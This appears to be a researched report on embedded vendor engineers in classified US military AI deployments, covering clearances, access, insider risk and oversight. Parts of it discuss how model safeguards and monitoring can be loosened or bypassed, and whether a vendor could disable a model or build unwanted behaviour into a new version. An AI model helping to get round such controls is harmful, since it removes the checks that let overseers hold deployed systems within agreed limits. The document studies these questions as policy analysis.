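# Vendor Engineers Inside Classified AI Deployments: Access, Insider Risk and Independent Oversight

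## Classified networks, clearances and vendor staff: the basic terms

Embedded vendor staff work inside a government organisation while employed by an AI developer. US defence and intelligence agencies have used commercial large language models since 2024. These programs are trained on enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and, with the right tools, carry out tasks. Some now run on networks that hold state secrets, where someone has to install and maintain them. In February 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to supply models for classified use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promised "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers", with cleared safety researchers also involved. A forward-deployed engineer is stationed with a customer to adapt and run the company's product there. "Department of War" is the name the executive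 branch has used since September 2025 for the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon.

Such an engineer would typically work in a guarded room without a phone, adjusting their company's model for nearby analysts. Most colleagues outside, including those who trained the model, may not be told what the analysts ask it or which documents it processes. If the model gives a bad answer based on secret material, the engineer cannot simply call the office and describe the problem.

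The arrangement raises three questions. The first is what this person can reach, on the network and in the model. The second is what harm the person could do there, on purpose or by mistake. Security officials call this insider risk. The third is who judges whether the product is good enough to keep, when the people who understand it best work for the company that sells it.

### Who may see classified information

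A clearance is the government's finding that a person can be trusted with classified information up to a given level. Information is classified Secret if its release could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes this finding for soldiers, the Pentagon's civilian staff and its contractors' employees, so the same agency clears army officers and an AI company's engineers.

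A clearance doesn't give its holder access to classified information unless they also have a need-to-know. Under the definition in DCSA's *FAQS*, which comes from Executive Order 12968, an authorized holder of the information decides whether the person requires it for official work. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, quotes a former CIA analyst's example that an analyst who covers Iraq has no reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. Similarly, a Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle a vendor's engineer to read what analysts type, even though the engineer may well maintain the machine that stores it.

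The company also needs a clearance, called a facility clearance even though it covers the organisation and not a building. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for one itself and needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and be free of foreign ownership or influence strong enough to concern the government. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat programme must all be eligible for access. Employees cannot see classified information until the government has cleared both them and the company.

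Storing classified material requires a further approval. An AI developer can therefore have fully cleared engineers at a government site but a head office that is not allowed to store classified material. Any classified notes the engineers make must then stay at the site.

DCSA vetted the AI developer Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. A developer may replace its models several times in that time. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, wants to shorten the wait, and Vincent (2026) reported in September on its plan for startups in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*.

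### Rooms, networks and Impact Levels

Cleared people read classified material in secure facilities, which are rooms with controlled entry where visitors leave their phones at the door. US intelligence agencies apply Intelligence Community Directive 705 to the rooms and Directive 503 to the computer systems inside them. The data centres behind a classified cloud must also meet such standards. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) lists both directives among the approvals for Azure Government Secret.

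The classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, so software and updates have to come in through a controlled transfer. An air-gapped network can still link users at many sites, as SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information, does.

The Pentagon uses numbered Impact Levels for cloud services, with higher numbers for more sensitive data. Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarises the conditions in the Pentagon's cloud security guide. The provider must keep the infrastructure physically separate from that of its ordinary customers, house it in facilities approved for classified work and connect it only to SIPRNet. Citizenship restrictions also apply to the provider's staff. A classified cloud may therefore run much the same software as the public one, but in different buildings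 and with different staff. It can also be small. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced a Level 6 authorization for an air-gapped appliance as well as for Google's larger isolated cloud.

Level 7 is less clearly defined. The guide's scale stops at 6, as Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* points out, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes 7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced in May 2026, are to deploy their technology at both levels, but outsiders can use the guide to look up only the requirements for a Level 6 host.

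### Weights, safeguards and permissions

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds them can run or modify the model, so developers guard them, and it matters who has a copy inside a classified network.

The safety stack is the set of safeguards for a model in use: its safety training, its misuse classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block harmful requests), its monitoring and its refusal settings. Safety training changes the model's weights and so moves with them. Classifiers and monitoring run alongside the model, so an operator can install, alter or omit them.

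A vendor's safeguards, and its control over them, can differ between deployments. The commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The district court found that Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt, cannot intervene, and stores the scores where Anthropic cannot read them. OpenAI says that it runs the safety stack for its classified models itself and keeps full discretion over it.

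Privileged access is permission to change a system's settings, software or logs. An analyst with ordinary access types questions, while an administrator with privileged access might rewrite the instructions that the model receives before each question, loosen a classifier, or delete the record of these changes.

An authorization to operate is a government official's formal decision to accept a system's risks and let it run. Cloud providers can first obtain a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which saves each military office from repeating the whole review. Authorization mainly concerns security. A system can be well defended against intruders and still give an analyst wrong answers, so the model also needs testing.

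### From the developer's servers to a classified user

Public information only partly explains how a model is deployed on a classified network. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary in July that the Pentagon had given no details of its contracts with AI companies except that they allow all "lawful operational use", although OpenAI has published some clauses from its own contract. The fullest public account is the district court's, and it covers only Anthropic. The rest is inferred from company statements and the general rules for such networks. The process has five steps: transfer, installation, configuration, use and update.

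Transfer begins when the developer hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a contractor already working there. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and they have to cross the air gap. On classified networks generally, cleared staff either carry files over on drives they have scanned for malicious code or send them through a guarded link. The developer's employees prepare the files and may accompany them, but they don't have to. The court found that Anthropic's role in deployment is limited to providing the model.

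Installation puts the model on a host, usually a classified cloud such as the one AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs for Secret data. Another company often supplies the platform through which users reach the model. German recounts that Claude arrived on the Pentagon's classified networks this way, through a 2024 deal with AWS and the software company Palantir. The cleared staff on site at this stage may therefore come from several firms and include no one from the developer.

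The cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model before anyone approves it for operational use. They run security tests, give the model prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests of its models, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

Configuration adapts a general model for one office. Someone writes its standing instructions, connects it to collections of documents and sets who may use it for what. Need-to-know complicates the connection to documents, because if an agency trained a model on all of its files, any user might be able to extract any secret from it. The common solution is retrieval-augmented generation, which keeps the files in a separate, restricted store. When a user asks a question, the system searches only the files that user may read and passes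 relevant passages to the model along with the question. If an Iraq analyst has no access to reports on China, the system passes none of them to the model.

Developers do some tailoring before on-site configuration. Anthropic, for example, built Claude Gov based on feedback from its government customers. But a developer's engineer is most likely to be present during on-site configuration, because the engineer's job is to adapt the product there. This work may also require privileged access.

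An analyst types a question and reads the answer, and many systems then erase the session. According to evidence from Anthropic, which the government did not rebut, the company cannot see the prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. OpenAI wants its own cleared people "in the loop" and says its set-up will let it verify independently that nobody crosses the agreed limits. On a closed network, that would require either a cleared employee inside or a government willing to pass the results out. An engineer working beside users also sees whatever they choose to show on their screens.

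Models differ most from ordinary software in how they are updated. A deployed Claude model does not learn from its users or drift on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it. The company has to train a complete replacement, which goes through testing again. The parts around the weights are easier to change. OpenAI speaks of "running and updating classifiers", and an office can revise its instructions or document library without changing the model. Customers can also do some of the work themselves, using tools that Microsoft (2025) offers on its Secret and Top Secret clouds to monitor, retrain and redeploy models, including open-source ones. Vendor staff may be present to load new classifiers, or to find out which of an office's settings no longer work with the replacement model.

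### Why agencies want the developer's people

Few government employees know how a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, goes wrong. Justice Department lawyers came close to conceding this in Anthropic's lawsuit when they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers had reason to stress the difficulty because they were defending the Pentagon's distrust of a supplier, and the Pentagon does test each new Claude model before using it. But a test can show that a model fails on a certain kind of prompt without showing why, or what the next failure will look like. Knowing how the developer trained the model helps answer those questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,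 claimed such knowledge in a January 2026 email to the Pentagon, writing that the company's proposed limits on use came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

Most of the people with that knowledge work outside the air-gapped network that holds the prompts that exposed the failure. Sending a cleared engineer in is easier than getting the prompts out.

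Working near users is useful in itself, whoever the employer is. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technology experts who prototyped dozens of apps while working beside US Transportation Command staff during the Iran war.

Frequent model changes add to the demand. Developers release new models every few months, and the Pentagon also changes suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. What an office has learned about Claude's weaknesses will apply only partly to whatever replaces it. The Pentagon is recruiting its own technologists for AI work, but Tucker (2026) reported in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* that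 they will serve for two years. The models they learn on may be replaced before their terms end.

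## What embedded AI engineers are hired to do

AI developers took the role of forward-deployed engineer from Palantir, the data-analysis company whose software helped bring Claude onto the Pentagon's classified networks. Much of the evidence that the role works also comes from Palantir.

### A job that began at Palantir

Palantir made its name in counter-terrorism and espionage work and sold only to governments until about 2010, as Fortune reported. Its founders knew no spies when they started, so they built a demonstration to win their first intelligence customers, according to shivanathd's *The Difference Between a Forward Deployed Engineer and a Consultant*. Perspective AI, a software vendor, traces the forward-deployed engineering role to 2003–2005, when Palantir was selling its Gotham product to the CIA and to Army intelligence units. The customers' data was classified, and engineers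 at headquarters could not solve problems they were not allowed to see, so Palantir sent engineers to the customers.

Both of these accounts are later retellings. In *Reflections on Palantir*, the former employee nabeelqu gives a first-hand account of what the company became, and recalls joining a firm with two types of engineer, one of which, called FDEs, worked with customers. Palantir still hires for the role. Clera's *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*, a reposted Palantir job advertisement, describes a team of a few engineers and some non-technical colleagues who act like a start-up with a single customer. They choose which Palantir products the customer needs and install them on hardware as small as one server blade.

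The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Kraus (2026), reviewing a history of the project, calls Maven arguably the US military's most significant AI effort and says Palantir was instrumental in building its main platform, the Maven Smart System. The platform puts satellite images, radar, ship trackers and classified intelligence on one screen and uses computer vision to pick out possible targets.

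*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned Maven into a working tool. Pentagon leaders had wanted Maven for intelligence, but they changed direction when the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises showed that it could improve how the Army directs artillery fire. The study lists "embedded engineering" among the reasons for success, along with constant revision of the software as new problems came up, leaders who understood both the technology and the military problem, and officials willing to drop their first plan. Because this is a single case and the success had several causes, the study cannot show how much the engineers contributed.

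NATO divides the work differently on its own version of Maven. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO task force, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that Palantir's engineers supply the software and the system models, and military users build the applications. Users had built just under 50 applications by then, and David expected online training to produce hundreds of builders by the end of the year. If that works, NATO will need Palantir's engineers for the platform but not for each new use of it.

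### The July 2025 prototype agreements

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office wanted the companies' "technology and talent" to build agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of tasks. The deals are "other transaction agreements", contracts that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes.

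The $200 million is a ceiling, and the sums on record are far lower. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. Contract records on HigherGov, a procurement database, show that the government later extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. That would pay for only a handful of senior engineers. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training" under a separate one-year agreement (HigherGov, 2025). The database may not capture payments for classified work.

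Vendors may also be absorbing the cost of their engineers. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that xAI would offer its Grok models to federal agencies for 42 cents per organisation and commit dedicated engineers to help install them (GSA, 2025). That fee doesn't cover the engineers' pay, so xAI presumably expects to earn the money back later.

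In public, the companies described the defence work in general terms. xAI (2025) advertised forward-deployed engineers with government clearances and custom models for particular missions. Anthropic promised to work directly with the Pentagon to find where its models would be most useful, then build prototypes fine-tuned, or trained further, on the Pentagon's own data. OpenAI (2025) offered "hands-on support" and early information about coming products. Its examples of the work were health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence. The Pentagon's award notice for the same agreement also covered warfighting.

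The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, which it described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. All four contracts contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the companies and the Pentagon share information with each other.

The companies may receive benchmark datasets (test problems drawn from military uses) and briefings on the Pentagon's missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI. The stated purpose of the briefings is to inform how the companies develop and release their technology. A developer that knows what military analysts struggle with can work on those problems before releasing its next model, and it also learns what the Pentagon is likely to buy.

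In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google is to report, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, where participants play through a simulated crisis. Much of the job is therefore closer to advising and teaching than to installing software.

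The companies must also forecast the risks of their own products, which critics see as a conflict of interest. The contracts call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", on the reasoning that frontier developers can anticipate the next wave of models and spare the Pentagon a "strategic surprise". That reasoning has some merit, since a developer knows about an unreleased model's abilities months before any customer can test it.

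Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first time anyone had spelled out the extent of the collaboration. The papers set out what the companies agreed to do, but not which briefings and exercises took place or who attended. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables whose descriptions the government has blacked out.

### OpenAI's engineers and the redacted oversight section

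OpenAI's contract changed on 27 February 2026, when the company agreed to put its models on classified networks. Under the new text, OpenAI engineers work within the military and help government employees install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, service components and theatre components. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as transport. The Army, Navy and other services provide forces to those commands through service components, while theatre components operate in a particular area of conflict. An engineer could therefore work in an office near Washington or at a headquarters running a war. The clause permits these placements but does not show how many engineers have gone or where.

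A day later, OpenAI described a second role for its cleared staff. It had promised to keep them, including safety researchers, "in the loop", and it cited their involvement as "additional assurance" that the military would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to power autonomous weapons. It also gave their presence as one reason its limits would be easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract.

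An engineer who depends on an office's goodwill may find it hard to both help that office and check on it. The amendment's clause on deployable engineers covers only helping the customer. Checking may be covered in the section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. Outsiders cannot tell whether an OpenAI researcher may read a sample of prompts or receives only summaries, or whether the researcher has any right to object. A person "in the loop" is usually someone who must approve a decision before it takes effect, but OpenAI does not claim in its post that its staff have that power.

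The papers that The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this proves little. When The Intercept published, the government had released only OpenAI's classified-network contract, and the other vendors' equivalent contracts may contain a similar section.

Embedded engineers might also have to make a model refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an expanded version of the contract, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". This version defines them as models for national security use that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that number.

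OpenAI replied that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days later said it was not final. A Pentagon spokesman then said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The 27 February amendment keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government has redacted the text beneath it.

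The Pentagon evidently wanted a model that refuses less, whatever OpenAI finally agreed to. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. It could also have meant something milder, since a consumer chatbot that declines to discuss bomb-making would be useless to an analyst studying a bomb attack, and someone has to find and correct such refusals. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training or with the "guardrails off". An engineer adjusting refusals in a classified office would have to decide, case by case, which are mistakes.

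On 2 March OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement.

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect government networks. In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there, a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The engineers were helping the agency to use and customise Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They showed officials how to use the model properly and built custom applications with them, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

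The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, who did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations. The customising could help the agency break into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but it could equally serve defence. Axios' *Scoop*, which revealed the NSA's use of Mythos in April, noted that other organisations with access mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In August the New York Times reported that the agency was using Mythos both to check American military networks and to search for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian infrastructure. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, summarised that report for a Russian security site and described the use as experimental.

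The placement is odd because the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on military use. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) called the arrangement "legally murky". But the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the continued supply of Claude to the NSA, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*.

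Part of the reason was that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, whereas Mythos also ran on older ones. The NSA may therefore have taken Anthropic's engineers because it needed Anthropic's model, not because it had compared vendor staff with its own and preferred them. The contract then being finalised would bar the model from processing Americans' data, and the White House hoped to use it as a template for other companies.

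The exclusion and the exception both continued all summer. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and command software by 1 September, but a month later it told them they could leave the products in place for now. The military said it had almost entirely replaced the government version of Claude and had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is unclear whether the engineers stayed throughout.

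If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic does more at the NSA than it does elsewhere in the Pentagon, where the district court found that its role in deployment ends once it has provided the model. Both accounts can be true because the NSA was negotiating its own contract. They also show that a developer can be absent from one classified system while its staff work beside the users of another.

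### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals to deploy more companies' products on its classified networks. Washington Examiner's early report, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as Google, whose deal was already known. The Pentagon's release also includes Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) explains. The Examiner reported that OpenAI and SpaceX were already working with the Pentagon on military uses, and that the new agreements extended that work to everyday operations.

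The eight companies do very different things. Nvidia mainly designs chips, Oracle runs data centres, and Reflection develops models. An engineer from a model developer might work almost entirely on a model's instructions, while one from a cloud company might keep servers running and never work on those instructions.

The War Department says only that the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products on the Secret and higher networks. Resources could mean engineers, computing power or money. The department does not mention embedded staff in its release or say who will oversee the products in use. It says it wants to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Having eight suppliers should make it easier to replace any one of them, but it could also bring more outside engineers into classified offices, because each company's staff know their own product best.

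More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, in its first five months. No developer could embed engineers with more than a tiny fraction of them, so embedding makes sense mainly for offices with unusual data or urgent problems.

### Transportation Command's own specialists

Agencies can also embed their own people. US Transportation Command, or Transcom, moves troops and cargo around the world for the rest of the military. When the Iran war began in February 2026, its leaders moved data scientists and engineers from its analysis centre, who normally worked in another building, onto the floor of the operations centre. Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that the group produced roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks.

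The specialists could see the movement of forces and the Iranian attacks on the same screens as everyone else. Operations staff brought them problems, and Samuelson asked for a basic working solution within 24 hours. The team then revised it as users commented.

One tool went through the many incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect Transcom, such as changes in which countries would let American aircraft fly over. Another produced a morning summary for the commander of what had moved in the past 24 hours and what had arrived late. It took about 15 seconds to write the summary, which had previously occupied four or five people. Some of the prototypes were still in use in the autumn.

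Samuelson was describing his own programme, and a count of apps does not measure how accurate they were or how many people relied on them. The specialists may not all have been government employees. Samuelson identified them by their office, the Joint Distribution Process Analysis Center, and military analysis centres often use contractors. But they belonged to the command's own organisation and already knew its data and work.

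Transcom also relied on a vendor. Its team built everything in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Samuelson called the most powerful tool available, with little else on the market to match it. Like the NATO staff, the specialists added applications to a platform that a company had already built and connected to the data. Their success suggests that an agency can build useful tools quickly without a vendor's engineers if the platform works and the agency has skilled people of its own. It offers less evidence about what happens when the underlying model misbehaves.

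### The case for sending the vendor's people

Suppose the morning summary leaves out an important cable, and an officer notices only by chance. The search software may have failed to fetch the cable, the office's standing instructions to the model may have excluded that kind of message, or the model may have received the cable but missed it among hundreds of pages. A good government technician can find the first two faults. The third is harder to find, but someone from the developer may recognise it at once, and know a way around it and whether the next version has the same weakness.

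When a tool fails on a classified cable, a cleared engineer with the necessary access can look at the cable with the officer who needed it and try a correction the same day. Otherwise, the company's staff would have to reproduce the failure without the documents that caused it, which might take weeks, and in a war a delay that long can make the tool worthless.

The developer's engineers may also have seen earlier versions fail, and can warn an office before it builds its routine around something the model does badly. Someone who watches users every day will notice failures that nobody reports, such as an analyst who has stopped checking the model's answers.

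A company with no engineers inside a classified deployment may not learn about even the most serious uses of its product. On the first day of the Iran war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part, he said he did not know. If a model did contribute to an error of that kind, its developer would need to know about it to prevent another.

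Transcom's experience weakens the case that vendor engineers are needed for speed, since the command's own specialists also delivered within a day. The case that they are needed for their expertise is stronger, at least for faults in the model itself. The most valuable benefit is that the vendor learns about failures early. This is also the hardest benefit to secure because, under secrecy rules, an engineer may be allowed to fix a fault for one office but not to tell the colleagues training the next model what caused it.

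## What vendor staff can see and change in a classified system

A vendor's engineer who wants to know why a tool missed an important cable has to read the cable, the model's answer, or the system's record of what happened. To repair the fault, the engineer also has to change part of the system. An agency can permit some of these actions without permitting the others.

The table compares seven permissions under three arrangements. In the first, the developer hands over a sealed model and keeps no access to it, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov at the Pentagon. In the second, the developer runs the safety stack itself inside a classified cloud, as OpenAI says it does. In the third, the developer's engineers work on site with accounts on the network. These arrangements can overlap. For example, OpenAI has promised both its own safety stack and engineers on site.

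Entries marked "documented" are based on the August 2026 federal court order, Anthropic's court filings, or OpenAI's statement and contract. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how such systems usually work or what the job would require.

| Permission | Sealed model, no vendor access | Vendor-run safety stack in a classified cloud | Engineers on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and outputs | No (documented) | Classifiers must read them; staff may or may not (inferred) | Whatever users show them, and more with permission (inferred) |
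| Read logs | No access to risk scores or runtime monitoring (documented) | Probably some, to check for breaches (inferred) | Only with a separate grant (inferred) |
| Change system instructions | No (inferred) | Unclear; the customer probably controls them (inferred) | Probably, as part of adapting the product (inferred) |
| Change misuse classifiers | No (documented) | Yes (documented) | Possible with privileged access (inferred) |
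| Fine-tune the model | Only before delivery (documented) | Probably before delivery (inferred) | Possible if the site has the weights and computing power (inferred) |
| Install a new version | Vendor supplies it; the Pentagon tests and approves it (documented) | Vendor updates classifiers (documented); a new model probably needs government approval (inferred) | Engineers help government staff install it (documented); approval stays with the government (inferred) |
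| Switch the model off | No (documented) | Vendor may end the contract after a breach (documented); it could probably block requests too (inferred) | Only with administrator rights (inferred) |

No public document lists the permissions of an engineer on site, so the last column mostly shows the access the work seems to require. An agency could grant much less, for example by having the engineer stand beside a government administrator and suggest what to type.

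### What Anthropic could not reach

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The memorandum was the only analysis behind the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this.

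Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work answered in declarations that the company had no back door and could not see into or control a model after delivery. The government stopped defending the claim about interference in mid-operation. It had also audited the Anthropic technology on its systems and did not claim to have found tampering.

This evidence comes from the company that stood to gain from it, but it is fairly reliable for the systems in the case. The Pentagon controls the networks and had strong reason to look for a back door, yet it did not point to one. The evidence is weak for the NSA, where Anthropic's engineers reportedly worked beside the users.

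Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit before the federal appeals court in Washington, addresses both the model and its safeguards. It states that once Claude is running on a partner's platform, the company cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) or other monitoring.

Anthropic therefore relied on the Pentagon to follow the limits it cared about most, its usage policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found that the company had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not directly see whether the Pentagon obeyed it. Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them, in real time, to get an exception. Even if he remembered correctly, refusing an exception would not have stopped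 the model from answering.

Information can still reach a vendor by other routes. An Anthropic executive questioned a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. If the declarations are right, the executive cannot have learned of Claude's use from the model's logs. Rumour and conversation between companies are poor substitutes for monitoring because they reach the vendor late and without details.

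A developer's training choices affect how a model behaves even when the developer cannot access it. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that its commercial models might refuse to handle, and it could train the next version to be more or less willing. The appeals court relied on this point in September 2026, when it upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a risk. The judges reasoned that the absence of a "kill switch" did not settle the matter, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

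The two courts disagreed about the law, but their accounts of the technology are consistent. Sealing the model prevents the vendor from interfering with a version already in use, but not from building unwanted behaviour into the next one. To guard against that, the Pentagon relies on testing each version before use and on being able to refuse an upgrade. The district court noted that the government had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault, though this is weaker than evidence that they would catch one.

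### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which it runs and updates the safeguards itself. Its statement on the February 2026 agreement also rules out deployment on edge devices, meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. The company's cloud safeguards would not cover a model running on a drone.

What the classifiers report determines how much OpenAI's staff would have to read to verify that the Pentagon keeps to the agreed limits. A classifier might block a request without reporting it, report only the number of requests it flagged, or send the flagged text to a cleared reviewer. If it reported only that it had flagged 40 requests in a week, OpenAI could not tell whether they came from an official compiling files on Americans or from an analyst studying a foreign police force. To verify a breach, a person would have to read at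 least some of the text, and OpenAI has not said whether the Pentagon allows this.

Because OpenAI runs the classifiers, it could also, in principle, disable the system by updating a filter to block everything, unless the government must approve each update first. Michael feared that Anthropic had this kind of power. By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more continuing technical control over its product than Anthropic had over Claude.

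Wei Peng and Wesley Shu argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) that a state should own the rules that determine which requests a model refuses, which version runs and what the logs record. Under their proposal, a commercial model would be one replaceable part of a government-owned system. They say a supplier can shape military decisions without giving orders by building restrictions into the model, changing a safeguard in an update, threatening to withdraw, or withholding the reasons for a refusal. Officers may also adapt their habits to what the product does easily.

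Their paper is conceptual, with no experiment or case comparison, and its proposed design would remove the check that OpenAI advertises. Which approach is better depends on whom the safeguard is meant to restrain. The government can run the classifiers as well as the vendor can to guard against a careless analyst or a foreign intruder, provided it has the skill. But a classifier that the government can loosen on its own offers little protection against the government itself misusing the model.

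### Six controls on an engineer's account

An agency that gives vendor staff access can still limit what each person does. The main US catalogue of controls for this is Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agencies choose controls from it for classified and other national security systems under Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems. NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general. In August 2025, it updated the catalogue's fifth revision and proposed supplements, called overlays, for AI.

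The agency begins with least privilege (control AC-6 in the catalogue), which gives each account only the permissions its holder's task requires. An engineer who tunes a classifier needs to change its settings but not to open the document library. The agency should also remove permissions when the task ends. Embedded staff make this harder, because someone who helps with a different problem every week tends to collect permissions.

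The next step is separation of duties (control AC-5), which divides the work so that nobody can make a sensitive change alone. One person writes the change, another tests it and a third installs it. NIST advises that those who administer access should not also administer the audit records. A small classified office may have too few cleared people to fill all these roles and may be tempted to give several of them to the vendor's engineer.

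The system can require two people to approve the most dangerous commands before it carries them out, which NIST calls dual authorization or two-person control. This works only if the two people judge independently. Two engineers with the same employer, manager and deadline meet the software's requirement but provide a weak check, so one approver should be a government employee. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns agencies to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could itself cause harm.

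When someone without the necessary clearance or access has to repair a machine, control MA-5 requires an escort to watch the work. The enhanced version requires an escort who is cleared, has the right access and is "technically qualified". An escort who meets only the first two conditions can stop a visitor from photographing the screen but can't tell whether the visitor is repairing the machine or sabotaging it.

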